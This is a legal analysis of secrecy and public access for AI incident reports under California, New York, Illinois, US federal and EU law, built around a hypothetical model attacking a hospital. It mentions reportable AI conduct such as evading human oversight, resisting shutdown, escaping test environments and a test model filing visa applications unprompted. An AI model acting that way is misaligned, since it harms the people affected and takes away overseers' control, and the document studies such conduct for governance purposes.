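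The same is true of the attorney general's investigations. The attorney general has a general power under California's Government Code to issue investigative subpoenas, and SB 53 does not restrict it. Investigators could subpoena the developer's logs and compare them with the four items in its report. The public would not necessarily see the results, because the Public Records Act separately exempts the attorney general's investigation files. But if the attorney general sued, the complaint would normally become a public court record.

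Cal OES's own papers about an incident are harder to classify. A letter asking the developer for more information, or a staff memo criticising its account, is not a report "submitted to" the office. The select agent exemption has a similar gap. A 24-hour notice to a police department is also hard to classify, because subdivision (f) mentions only reports that go to Cal OES. The police might cite the exemption for investigative files.

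Developers can still choose what to publish about an incident. SB 53 requires them to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Neither that report nor the safety framework has to list past incidents. After the attack on the hospital, the developer could file a frank report with Cal OES and post a vague statement on its website. The ban on misleading statements also covers the website, but only officials could compare the two accounts.

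Other laws may require an incident to be disclosed, and SB 53 leaves those duties intact. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September 2026, notes that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. All 50 states also require companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal data. If the model had copied patients' records, the hospital might have to notify the patients even while the developer's report stayed secret. None of these laws would apply to alarming behaviour in a test that exposed no data and caused investors no loss.

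### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to California's. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, says the three laws appear to be a deliberately coordinated set with shared definitions. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect on the same date, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50.

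| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of reports | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
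| Exempt documents | Incident reports, internal-use assessments, employee reports | Incident reports, internal-use assessments | The same three as California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers |
| Copies sent to other public bodies | No express rule | Expressly exempt | No express rule |
| Trade secrets and security when sharing | Officials must strongly consider them | Officials may consider them | Officials must strongly consider them |
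| First yearly report | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's law was originally broader. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An event had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but it did not have to hurt anyone. The attack on the hospital would probably have qualified even if no patient had been harmed.

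Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to bring the law closer to California's. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators agreed to largely rewrite the law to match California's language but secured a 72-hour deadline in place of the 15 days Hochul had proposed. They also made the 72 hours run from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer in New York could not wait for proof that its model had caused the patient's injury. Hochul signed the amendments that gave the law its present form in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).

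New York's confidentiality clause is almost as broad as California's. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) exempts whole incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's freedom of information law, again without requiring a finding that disclosure would cause harm. It also exempts any report that the office passes to another governmental entity. That settles the question California left open, but only for bodies under New York law, since New York cannot bind federal or California agencies.

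In exchange, New York lets officials share reports more widely. The New York office may send incident reports and internal-use assessments to other governmental entities at its discretion, and must consider sending them to the state attorney general. The law does not limit the recipients to New York or federal bodies, so the office could apparently tell Nevada about the hospital. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, legislators said the law "expands access to critical safety incident reports" compared with California's. The final text expands access only for government, and members of the public get no more than they do in California.

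New York does not list employee reports among the exempt documents, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no whistleblower chapter of its own. An employee who writes to the office about a frontier developer would have to hope that an ordinary exemption, such as the one for personal privacy, kept the letter secret. The employee might also argue that the letter was a critical safety incident report, since members of the public may file those.

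The New York regulator may be able to make incident reporting more public without new legislation. The act allows it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" to promote safety and transparency, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It could perhaps require developers to publish a short account of each incident, since the exemption protects documents held by the government and does not stop companies from publishing their own. Section 22757.13 gives Cal OES no comparable power.

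Illinois exempts the most documents but also requires an independent public account of each large developer's safety practices. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check their compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The public-records exemption covers any unredacted version that reaches the state, along with the auditor's notes and working papers. The state may rarely hold an unredacted version, because the act entitles officials only to a redacted copy.

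The audit might reveal some incidents. A safety framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The act requires the developer to follow its framework, and the auditor must note material departures from the act's requirements. An auditor who found that staff had ignored the warning signs before the hospital attack could say so in the published report. But the audit does not have to cover the section of the act that requires developers to report incidents, so an auditor could approve a company's procedures without checking whether it had ever failed to file a report.

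Illinois also seems to have made a drafting mistake. Its exemption covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but Section 30 says only that the act's duties add to those in other laws. The whistleblower protections are in Section 20. A court would probably read the clause as referring to Section 20, as the legislature evidently intended, but an employee deciding whether to come forward cannot be sure until a court does so or the legislature corrects the number.

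California, New York and Illinois all allow developers to satisfy the reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated. In California, a developer using this option might send its report only to the federal government. Cal OES would then have no report to review or include in its yearly total, and FOIA would determine what the public could see. New York avoids part of this problem by requiring the developer to send a copy to the state's office at the same time. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if that rule also requires comparable independent audits.

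### The federal reporting process

Before the autumn of 2026, no federal statute created a general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. In June, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers of designated models seven days to report incidents to the Department of Commerce. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists attempts to evade human oversight, resistance to being shut down and theft of model weights among the reportable events, and does not mention injury. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The bill would protect sensitive, classified and security-related information, which may be narrower than exempting every report in full.

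A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, closely follows the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its drafters also have to decide how far federal law should displace state law. If Congress replaced the state laws, the state exemptions might no longer cover new reports, and the wording of the federal exemption would matter much more.

The White House acted first, on 10 October 2026, when its new AI working group, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report out-of-control agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences, according to *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, an article by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. The group added that it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, a UA.News article relaying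 an account by the American outlet Axios, says the group called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. That account does not specify how the government will check compliance or what penalty a company would face for failing to report. The demand may still influence companies that want federal contracts or fear new regulation, but it is hard to call it a legal duty on this evidence.

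Other federal guidance issued the same month is openly voluntary. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. The practices address agents that act without instructions in ways that undermine their operators' controls, and include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guidance covers near misses that the state laws leave out, so a developer following it would tell federal officials about a model that escaped its test environment even if nobody was harmed.

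None of these accounts describes a confidentiality rule for the reports. A White House demand cannot create an exemption like the one for select agents, because FOIA's Exemption 3 requires a statute. Public access would therefore depend largely on who receives the report. If it went to the Department of Commerce, FOIA would apply, and officials could withhold confidential commercial information or anything they had properly classified. If it went to the Super Intelligence Force, FOIA might not apply, because the law does not cover White House offices whose only function is to advise and assist the President. In that case, a report that no statute protects could be harder to obtain than a Form 3, because officials must at least answer a request for a Form 3.

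Companies have no firm assurance of secrecy either. UA.News, citing a State Department official, reports that Anthropic told the department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, 19 in August and one in May. Anthropic had confirmed several incidents in a published report but had not named the systems involved, so the official made public a fact that the company had left out. The account does not suggest that the disclosure broke any rule.

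The federal government has become less open about its own AI safety work. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small Commerce Department division that tests new models and helped to write the incident guidance, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry, while others hope that closer ties to the President will bring it influence and money. The center might be well placed to check a developer's incident report against its own tests of the same model, but outsiders could not judge the comparison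 if it published neither the report nor the test results.

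## The EU duty to report serious incidents and its confidentiality rule

The EU AI Act places a duty of confidentiality on the officials who handle incident reports but, unlike California's law, does not exempt the reports as a class from public access. A separate law from 2001 governs requests for documents and normally requires the Commission to justify each passage it withholds. Nobody appears to have tested this combination in court, so it is uncertain whether a European journalist would learn more about an AI incident than a Californian journalist would.

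### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". According to the European Commission's *Recital 115*, the duty arises when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties of their own.

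The harms that make an incident serious under Article 3(49) are:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission interpreted these terms in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. The draft concerns high-risk AI systems and does not address Article 55, but the duties in both articles use the same definition, so the AI Office would probably interpret it in much the same way.

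Suppose an AI model stopped the infusion pumps at a hospital in Ghent. If a patient had to stay in hospital longer as a result, the draft would treat that as serious harm to health, and the developer would have to report it. If nurses restarted the pumps in time, the developer could argue that nothing reportable had happened, because the disruption would have to be irreversible. The draft's examples include patient records that cannot be restored and specialised equipment that is hard to replace. Damage to the pumps would count only if they could no longer serve their purpose. An infringement of fundamental rights would count only if it interfered significantly with those rights on a large scale.

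The EU definition therefore excludes most near misses, as California's does, but it requires much less harm than SB 53's catastrophic category. One serious injury is enough, and the cause can be indirect, as when a doctor relies on an AI system's faulty reading of a scan. The EU list has no equivalent of SB 53's deception category, so a model that deceived its developer without hurting anyone would not cause a serious incident under Article 3(49).

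It is less clear how the duty applies to a model that the developer never releases. According to act legal, the Code of Practice's reporting obligations cover a model's whole life, including the time before deployment. But the Act regulates companies that place models on the EU market, so a developer might argue that the Act does not cover a purely internal model.

### Models and high-risk systems

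Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the current text. Providers report to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. That authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, and national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident. Article 55 sets no comparable deadline for the AI Office to act on a report about a model.

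Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, and to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. The draft guidance gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft also requires companies that merely use a high-risk system to inform the provider of a serious incident within 24 hours. If they cannot reach the provider, they take on its reporting duties.

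The two duties can overlap when a company builds a high-risk system on its own model. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, incident reports about many such systems go to the AI Office. The office must pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is located. The seven-day deadline for acting also applies to these reports. If a company's hiring tool excluded applicants by ethnicity because of a flaw in the underlying model, the AI Office could receive two reports about the same flaw but have a fixed deadline for acting on only one.

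For now, the duty on models matters more. It has applied since 2 August 2025, as has Article 78 on confidentiality, according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The postponed rules include the article that classifies systems as high-risk, so Article 73 has little or nothing to apply to until those dates.

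The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

### Reporting under the Code of Practice

The Act does not define "without undue delay" in days for models. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does so for companies that sign it. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Code's deadlines mostly match those that Article 73 makes compulsory for high-risk systems:

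| Event | Code of Practice, for models | Article 73, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day deadline does not correspond to any of the harms in Article 3(49). If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a signatory would have five days to report the theft. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that the theft was not a serious incident, and the AI Office would then have to persuade a court that losing the weights was serious harm to property. The Code's reference to "cyberattacks" might also cover the attack on the hospital in Ghent, although the context suggests it means attacks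 on the developer.

Companies report in stages. Suppose a patient dies and the developer learns on 4 March that its model was involved. It must file an initial report by 14 March, then updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due within 60 days, by 29 June.

The initial report must give:

- the start and end dates of the incident
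- the harm and the victims
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- the company's response
- any action the company recommends to the authorities.

The final report must add a root cause analysis covering the inputs that led to the model's harmful output and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. California requires far less, so EU reports should be more useful to a regulator, but they also contain more that a company might want to hide.

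Signatories must also look for incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists media reports, research papers and incident databases among the sources they must monitor, and says they must give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents. A developer that ignored Belgian press coverage of the hospital attack and failed to report it could not easily claim that it had not known. It must keep its incident records for at least five years, so the AI Office can later compare them with the report.

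The Commission said its November 2025 reporting template would promote "consistent and transparent reporting", according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The form standardises what companies send to the Commission but does not give the public access to it. Given the staged deadlines, act legal said it would expect a field marking each report as initial, intermediate or final.

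The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing gives a company limited protection. act legal compares it to the EU's data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act goes further and bars authorities from using a company's breach notification in proceedings to fine it without its consent. The AI Act has no such bar. Since *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU courts have held that the Commission cannot force a company to admit an infringement but can demand facts and documents, even if they help to prove one.

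### What Article 78 protects

Article 55(3) brings incident reports under Article 78, the Act's general confidentiality rule. Article 78 binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces its opening paragraph, which requires them to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work so as to protect, in particular:

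- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information.

The protection of trade secrets does not apply in cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

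The EU treaties already forbid officials from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, even after they leave office. Article 78 extends a similar duty to outside experts and others who help to apply the Act. Recital 167 justifies this duty as a way to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities, and does not mention encouraging companies to report.

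Authorities must request only the data they strictly need, protect it against cyberattacks, and delete it when they no longer need it. A request for a report could therefore come too late, as it could for select agent records under the proposed three-year retention period. A journalist who asked about the hospital in 2032 might find that the AI Office had lawfully deleted its copy.

*Article 78*, an online guide to the provision, explains that the confidentiality rule does not affect authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, or anyone's duty to provide information under criminal law. The AI Office could therefore warn hospitals across Europe about the attack. It may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if necessary, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Article 78 does not require the AI Office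 to notify the European Parliament of an incident.

Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* includes another paragraph on consulting the national authority that supplied information before disclosing it. This paragraph seems meant for sensitive systems that police, border and asylum authorities use, so it would rarely affect a report that a developer sent directly to the AI Office.

Article 78 does not specify how long information stays confidential, or whether a whole report is confidential when only part of it contains a trade secret. It also does not mention requests from the public. The confidentiality duty applies "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes the EU's law on access to documents, but the article does not specify which prevails if the two conflict.

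The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted a stricter confidentiality rule narrowly in *Baumeister* (2018). An investor had asked Germany's financial regulator for its files on a fraudulent investment firm. The court held that information about a supervised firm was confidential only if it was not public and its release was likely to harm the firm, someone else or the system of supervision. If the courts read Article 78 the same way, it would protect only the sensitive passages of an incident report.

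### A request for the Ghent report

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents that the Commission holds, including those it receives from companies. A Belgian journalist could therefore ask the AI Office for the report about the hospital without giving a reason. The Commission would have 15 working days to reply and could take 15 more in exceptional cases. If it refused, the journalist could ask it to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court. The court could annul the refusal, but the Commission would then decide the request again.

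The Commission must consult the developer before releasing the developer's incident report, unless it is already clear whether the report should be released. The developer can object but has no veto. To withhold a passage, the Commission must show that releasing it would specifically and actually undermine a protected interest, and that the risk is foreseeable and not merely hypothetical.

The Commission must withhold a passage if releasing it would undermine public security or personal privacy, however great the public's interest in the incident. It must also withhold a passage if releasing it would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

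The Commission could not treat everything in the report as a commercial secret. The General Court held in *Terezakis v Commission* (2008) that not all information about a company and its business relations falls within its commercial interests. A description of the model's architecture probably falls within them. It is less clear that embarrassment to the company would allow the Commission to withhold the fact that staff ignored an alarm.

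The exception for investigations may be more useful to the Commission. In *France v Schlyter* (2017), the Court of Justice defined an investigation broadly, as a structured and formal procedure in which the Commission collects and analyses information to reach a position. The AI Office's review of an incident might meet that definition even if the Office never accused the developer of anything. But the exception protects the purpose of an investigation, and in *Schlyter* the Court found that releasing the document would not have undermined that purpose. In *Franchet and Byk v Commission* (2006), the General Court also refused to let the exception apply indefinitely while authorities decided whether to act on a finished investigation.

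If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. On the existing case law, an individual review of the Ghent report would probably produce something like this:

| Part of the report | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Date, name of the developer and general description of the harm | Release, unless it would hinder an investigation |
| Details that identify the patient | Withhold, on privacy grounds |
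| The weakness that let the model into the hospital's network | Withhold, at least until the hospital has fixed it |
| Model architecture and training methods | Withhold as commercially sensitive |
| Failed safeguards and ignored warnings | Uncertain; release becomes more likely after any investigation ends |

The journalist could also argue that the public interest overrides the developer's commercial interests or the needs of an investigation. The EU courts generally expect specific reasons and rarely accept a general appeal to transparency. The journalist might point out that other hospitals use the same model and cannot protect themselves without knowing why its safeguards failed. The Commission might answer that it can warn the hospitals privately. A requester cannot make this public interest argument under the select agent statute or SB 53.

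If the developer had also sent the report to a Belgian authority, the journalist could request it from that authority under national law. Article 78 also binds national authorities, but the exceptions and deadlines for such requests could differ from the EU's.

### Whether the whole report could be presumed secret

The Commission might avoid this review by relying on a general presumption. The EU courts have allowed it to presume, without examining each document, that releasing any document from certain kinds of file would harm a protected interest. When a presumption applies, the Commission does not have to release even part of the document. The requester must show that the presumption does not cover the document or that an overriding public interest justifies its release.

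The Court of Justice recognised such presumptions for state aid reviews in *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), merger control in *Commission v Éditions Odile Jacob* (2012), proceedings against member states in *LPN and Finland v Commission* (2013), and cartels in *Commission v EnBW* (2014). In the merger and cartel cases, the judges relied partly on other EU rules that restricted who could see the file and how the Commission could use it. Public access under Regulation 1049/2001 would have undermined those restrictions.

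The Commission could make a similar case for AI incident reports. Article 78 makes the information confidential, and the report may become part of an enforcement file. For AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, the 2026 amendment also provides that information the office collects with its investigative powers may be used only for the purposes of the Act. The amendment's recitals anticipate detailed rules on access to the file. These provisions don't directly cover an Article 55 report, which concerns a model rather than a system, but a court might see them as evidence of how the legislature wanted AI supervision to work.

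Court decisions on medicines weigh against a general presumption that incident reports are confidential. PTC Therapeutics sued to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing most of a clinical study report that the company had submitted for approval of a drug. The General Court held in 2018 that no general presumption of confidentiality covered such reports. The Court of Justice dismissed the company's appeal in 2020, adding that authorities may use a presumption but never have to. A clinical study report, like an incident report, is a company's account of a product's safety that the law requires it to give to a regulator. In *ClientEarth v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice also said that presumptions of confidentiality are exceptions to the right of access, and it refused to create one for the Commission's draft impact assessments.

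A presumption seems plausible if the Commission has opened formal proceedings against the developer over the incident. It is harder to defend for a report that the AI Office has read and filed without further action. The developer sent that report because the law required it, and there may be no investigation that releasing it could disrupt.

No EU court appears to have ruled on a request for an AI incident report. The courts have therefore not decided whether a general presumption covers these reports, whether the AI Office's routine review of one counts as an investigation, or whether Article 78 lets the Commission withhold anything that Regulation 1049/2001 would otherwise require it to release. They also have not decided how to weigh public safety against a developer's commercial interests. Until they do, the Commission can refuse a request on any of these grounds, and a journalist who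 challenges the refusal may have to spend years in court.

### What the Commission may publish

The Commission does not need a request to publish information. It could release a warning, a yearly count of incidents, or an account of one incident with the secrets removed. The General Court's test in *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), a case about publishing a cartel decision, gives some idea of the limits on publication. Professional secrecy protects information that only a limited number of people know, whose disclosure could cause serious harm, and whose confidentiality serves an interest that objectively deserves protection. The name of a company that newspapers had already linked to the attack would not meet the first condition.

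Articles 55 and 78 do not require the Commission to publish anything about the incidents companies report, not even a yearly summary like California's. The draft guidance lists transparency and public trust among the aims of reporting under Article 73, but a report can serve those aims only if some of its contents reach the public. Reports on high-risk systems may eventually lead to more publicity, because Article 73 links them to the EU's product safety rules, under which authorities already publish warnings about dangerous goods.

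The Commission does not appear to have published any report of a serious incident involving a general-purpose model, or any summary or count of such reports, although OpenAI notified EU authorities of an incident in 2026. The Commission would have few grounds to refuse a journalist who requested only the number of reports received, the dates and the type of harm, since those details would not normally reveal a trade secret. However, Regulation 1049/2001 covers existing documents, so the request would be most likely to succeed if the AI Office already kept a register or could extract the figures from a database with an ordinary search.

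## Security, trade secrets and candor as reasons for secrecy

The Commission must normally give a reason for each passage it withholds from an incident report, but the CDC and Cal OES do not have to, because Congress and the California Legislature decided in advance that every report may be withheld. Lawmakers and companies have given three main reasons for this secrecy. They say disclosure would help an attacker, reveal commercially valuable information, or discourage reporting. These reasons rest on different assumptions and justify different amounts of secrecy.

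### What each reason assumes

The security argument assumes that a report contains useful information that an attacker does not already have, and that publishing it would help attackers more than it would help people protect themselves. If a report describes a broken lock at a laboratory, a thief can use that information until someone repairs the lock. The argument therefore justifies withholding that passage until the repair, whether the laboratory or a government inspector wrote it. It does not justify withholding the fact that a supervisor ignored complaints about gloves.

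The commercial argument for secrecy covers trade secrets, which California law defines as information that derives economic value from not being generally known and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A training method can qualify, but an embarrassing accident generally does not, even if the news drives customers away, because they leave after learning something true about the company, not because a rival has copied its work. Trade secrets justify redacting passages until competitors learn the method or it becomes obsolete, and the company can choose to publish those passages at any time.

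The candor argument needs more assumptions. A company must have some real choice about whether to report or how much to admit, fear of publicity must be one reason it holds back, and it must trust the promise of secrecy. The authority must also use the extra information well enough to make up for the loss of outside scrutiny.

If the candor argument is right, secrecy should cover the whole report, especially the embarrassing parts. It should also last, since a company that expects publication in two years will write its report more guardedly. But the need for candor is little reason to keep an inspector's findings secret, because the inspector has to record them anyway.

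### Congress after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people. According to the Congressional Research Service, the attacks were small compared with the scenarios experts had imagined, but they strained the public health system and raised concern that the country was unprepared. President George W. Bush signed the bioterrorism act that contains the select agent exemption on 12 June 2002.

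Earlier law on select agents did not expressly address FOIA. *Laboratory Biosafety Regulation*, a chart for universities that compares the act with earlier law, notes that the CDC's registration application said its contents would be available under FOIA. Anyone could therefore have asked the CDC which laboratories had registered to transfer anthrax, and the CDC would have needed one of FOIA's general exemptions to refuse.

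The Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2002* (2001) reproduces an early version of the select agent exemption, which appeared in a defense spending bill before the Senate. It would have protected the identity and location of registered laboratories, the type and quantity of agents at each site, and the security around them, all of which a thief would want to know when choosing a target. The draft did not require laboratories to report thefts, losses or releases, so it had no exemption for those reports. It stated that agency heads could still disclose protected information for public health and safety, or to a congressional committee that asked for it.

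The final act added both the duty to report thefts and losses and the exemption for those reports. The House of Representatives' *Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002* (2002), the conference report that settled the final text, places the duty under "Safeguard and Security Requirements". The same subsection limits who may handle select agents and requires the Attorney General to check their names against criminal, immigration and national security databases.

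In an earlier House debate, reproduced in the Congressional Record, a speaker presented regulating select agents as part of preparing for further attacks, along with helping emergency services and protecting food and water. The chart for universities describes the exemption as a way to limit unauthorised access to critical information about select agents, and the duty to report releases as a way to involve public health authorities quickly. Neither the December draft nor the final act mentions encouraging laboratories to report.

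Security explains why Congress would hide a laboratory's location, but not why it exempted entire notifications. Congress may have treated Form 3 like the registration papers because both name the laboratory and the agent, but inspection reports contain the same facts and the act protects them much less. Lawmakers may have worried that officials would redact theft notices badly, or that someone could combine details from several notices to work out where the agents were. They may also have wanted to reassure laboratories, but caution about security seems more likely because so much of the surrounding text concerns theft and terrorism.

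### How SB 53 became more secretive

California's official reason is also security. In the finding that the state constitution requires, the Legislature wrote that the exempt documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The finding does not mention trade secrets or candor.

SB 53 opens with other findings that favour openness. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, records the Legislature's findings that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, and that "public-facing information sharing" is one of the key instruments for achieving transparency. But the finding on critical safety incidents concerns only reporting to the government, so that it can monitor and respond to emerging risks. The Legislature evidently wanted companies to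 tell the public how they manage risk in general and to report specific incidents to the government.

The bill changed considerably during 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the early July version, which would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights to the attorney general, even if nobody was hurt. Large developers would also have had to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The committee's summary of that version lists no public-records exemption.

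CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects the official digests of successive versions, shows how the exemption developed. One version exempted incident reports, employee reports and summaries of independent audits. Legislators then dropped the audit requirement and the exemption for audit summaries. In September they made Cal OES the recipient of incident reports and also exempted assessments of internal use.

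In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The changes limited several categories of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced public assessments of internal use with confidential summaries. The secrecy of those assessments was therefore partly a concession to opponents, who were worried about trade secrets as well as security. The Legislature's formal finding mentions only public safety and incident response.

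### What supporters and opponents said

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter that the committee quoted, they objected to sending Cal OES summaries of internal risk every three months. They warned that cybercriminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the requirements could make people less safe. But a public-records exemption does not stop anyone from hacking into Cal OES. If hacking is the main danger, the state needs to secure its computers and avoid collecting unnecessary details.

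The trade groups also said that letting companies redact published documents and justify the redactions was less effective than not requiring them to disclose sensitive information. They quoted the Governor's working group on frontier AI, which had written that companies could publish general details of risks without undermining security. The working group wanted companies to disclose specific weaknesses carefully, after warning those able to fix them. That advice supports delaying or redacting parts of an incident report, but it is a poor argument for exempting the whole report.

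Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill. It listed confidential summaries of internal risk among the bill's requirements, but its main argument was about competition. Without the law, it wrote, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. This argument about candor relies on making every large developer disclose, whereas the usual one relies on keeping the disclosures secret. Either measure might reassure a company worried that honesty would put it at a disadvantage.

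The committee came closest to the usual argument that confidentiality encourages candor. It expected the anonymised yearly summary, together with officials' discretion to share reports, to "foster greater cooperation" between regulators and industry. It neither claimed nor cited evidence that companies would otherwise report less.

Neither the trade groups nor Anthropic argued that the public should be able to read incident reports. The best argument for public access in the committee's analysis is about developers' risk assessments. To explain why developers should publish them, the committee cited the working group's comparison with the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The comparison applies at least as well to incident reports, which describe what has already gone wrong. A supporter of the exemption could answer that tobacco companies also hid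 their research from the government, while SB 53 requires developers to send their incident reports to Cal OES.

### Several reasons in the EU's rule

The EU's lawmakers gave several reasons for confidentiality. Article 78 of the AI Act lists interests to protect, including trade secrets and the effective implementation of the Act, and Recital 167 mentions cooperation between authorities. A Belgian regulator, for example, may be more willing to send its file to the AI Office if it trusts the officials there to keep it confidential.

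Article 78 of the EU AI Act does not list candor among its reasons for confidentiality. The Commission could argue that confidentiality protects the Act's "effective implementation", which is listed, because the Act will work badly if companies stop reporting. But the article's examples of effective implementation are inspections, investigations and audits. The Commission would also need evidence that releasing a particular report would make companies less candid, unless the courts accepted a general presumption of secrecy.

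### The three regimes compared

| | Select agent program | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials may or must withhold | Notifications of theft, loss or release, and four other kinds of record | Incident reports, assessments of internal use, certain employee reports | Confidential information that officials obtain under the Act |
| Whole or part | The whole notification, but only portions of an inspection report | The whole document | Normally only the sensitive parts, unless a court accepts a general presumption |
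| For how long | No time limit | No time limit | As long as the content justifies it, generally up to 30 years |
| Reason | Security, judging by the drafting history | Public safety and the response to incidents | Trade secrets, security, enforcement and cooperation between authorities |
| Who can still see the report | The federal program, law enforcement and Congress; health authorities receive notice of dangerous releases | Cal OES and the attorney general, who may send incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, federal authorities and other state agencies | The AI Office and national authorities, some foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements, and members of the public for parts that no exception covers |

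The EU's time limit comes from Regulation 1049/2001, the law on access to documents. Its exceptions to disclosure apply only while a document's content justifies protection, normally for at most 30 years, although protection for privacy, commercial interests and certain classified documents can last longer. Neither American exemption has such a rule, so no one becomes entitled to a report merely because time has passed.

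### Four facts an authority might withhold

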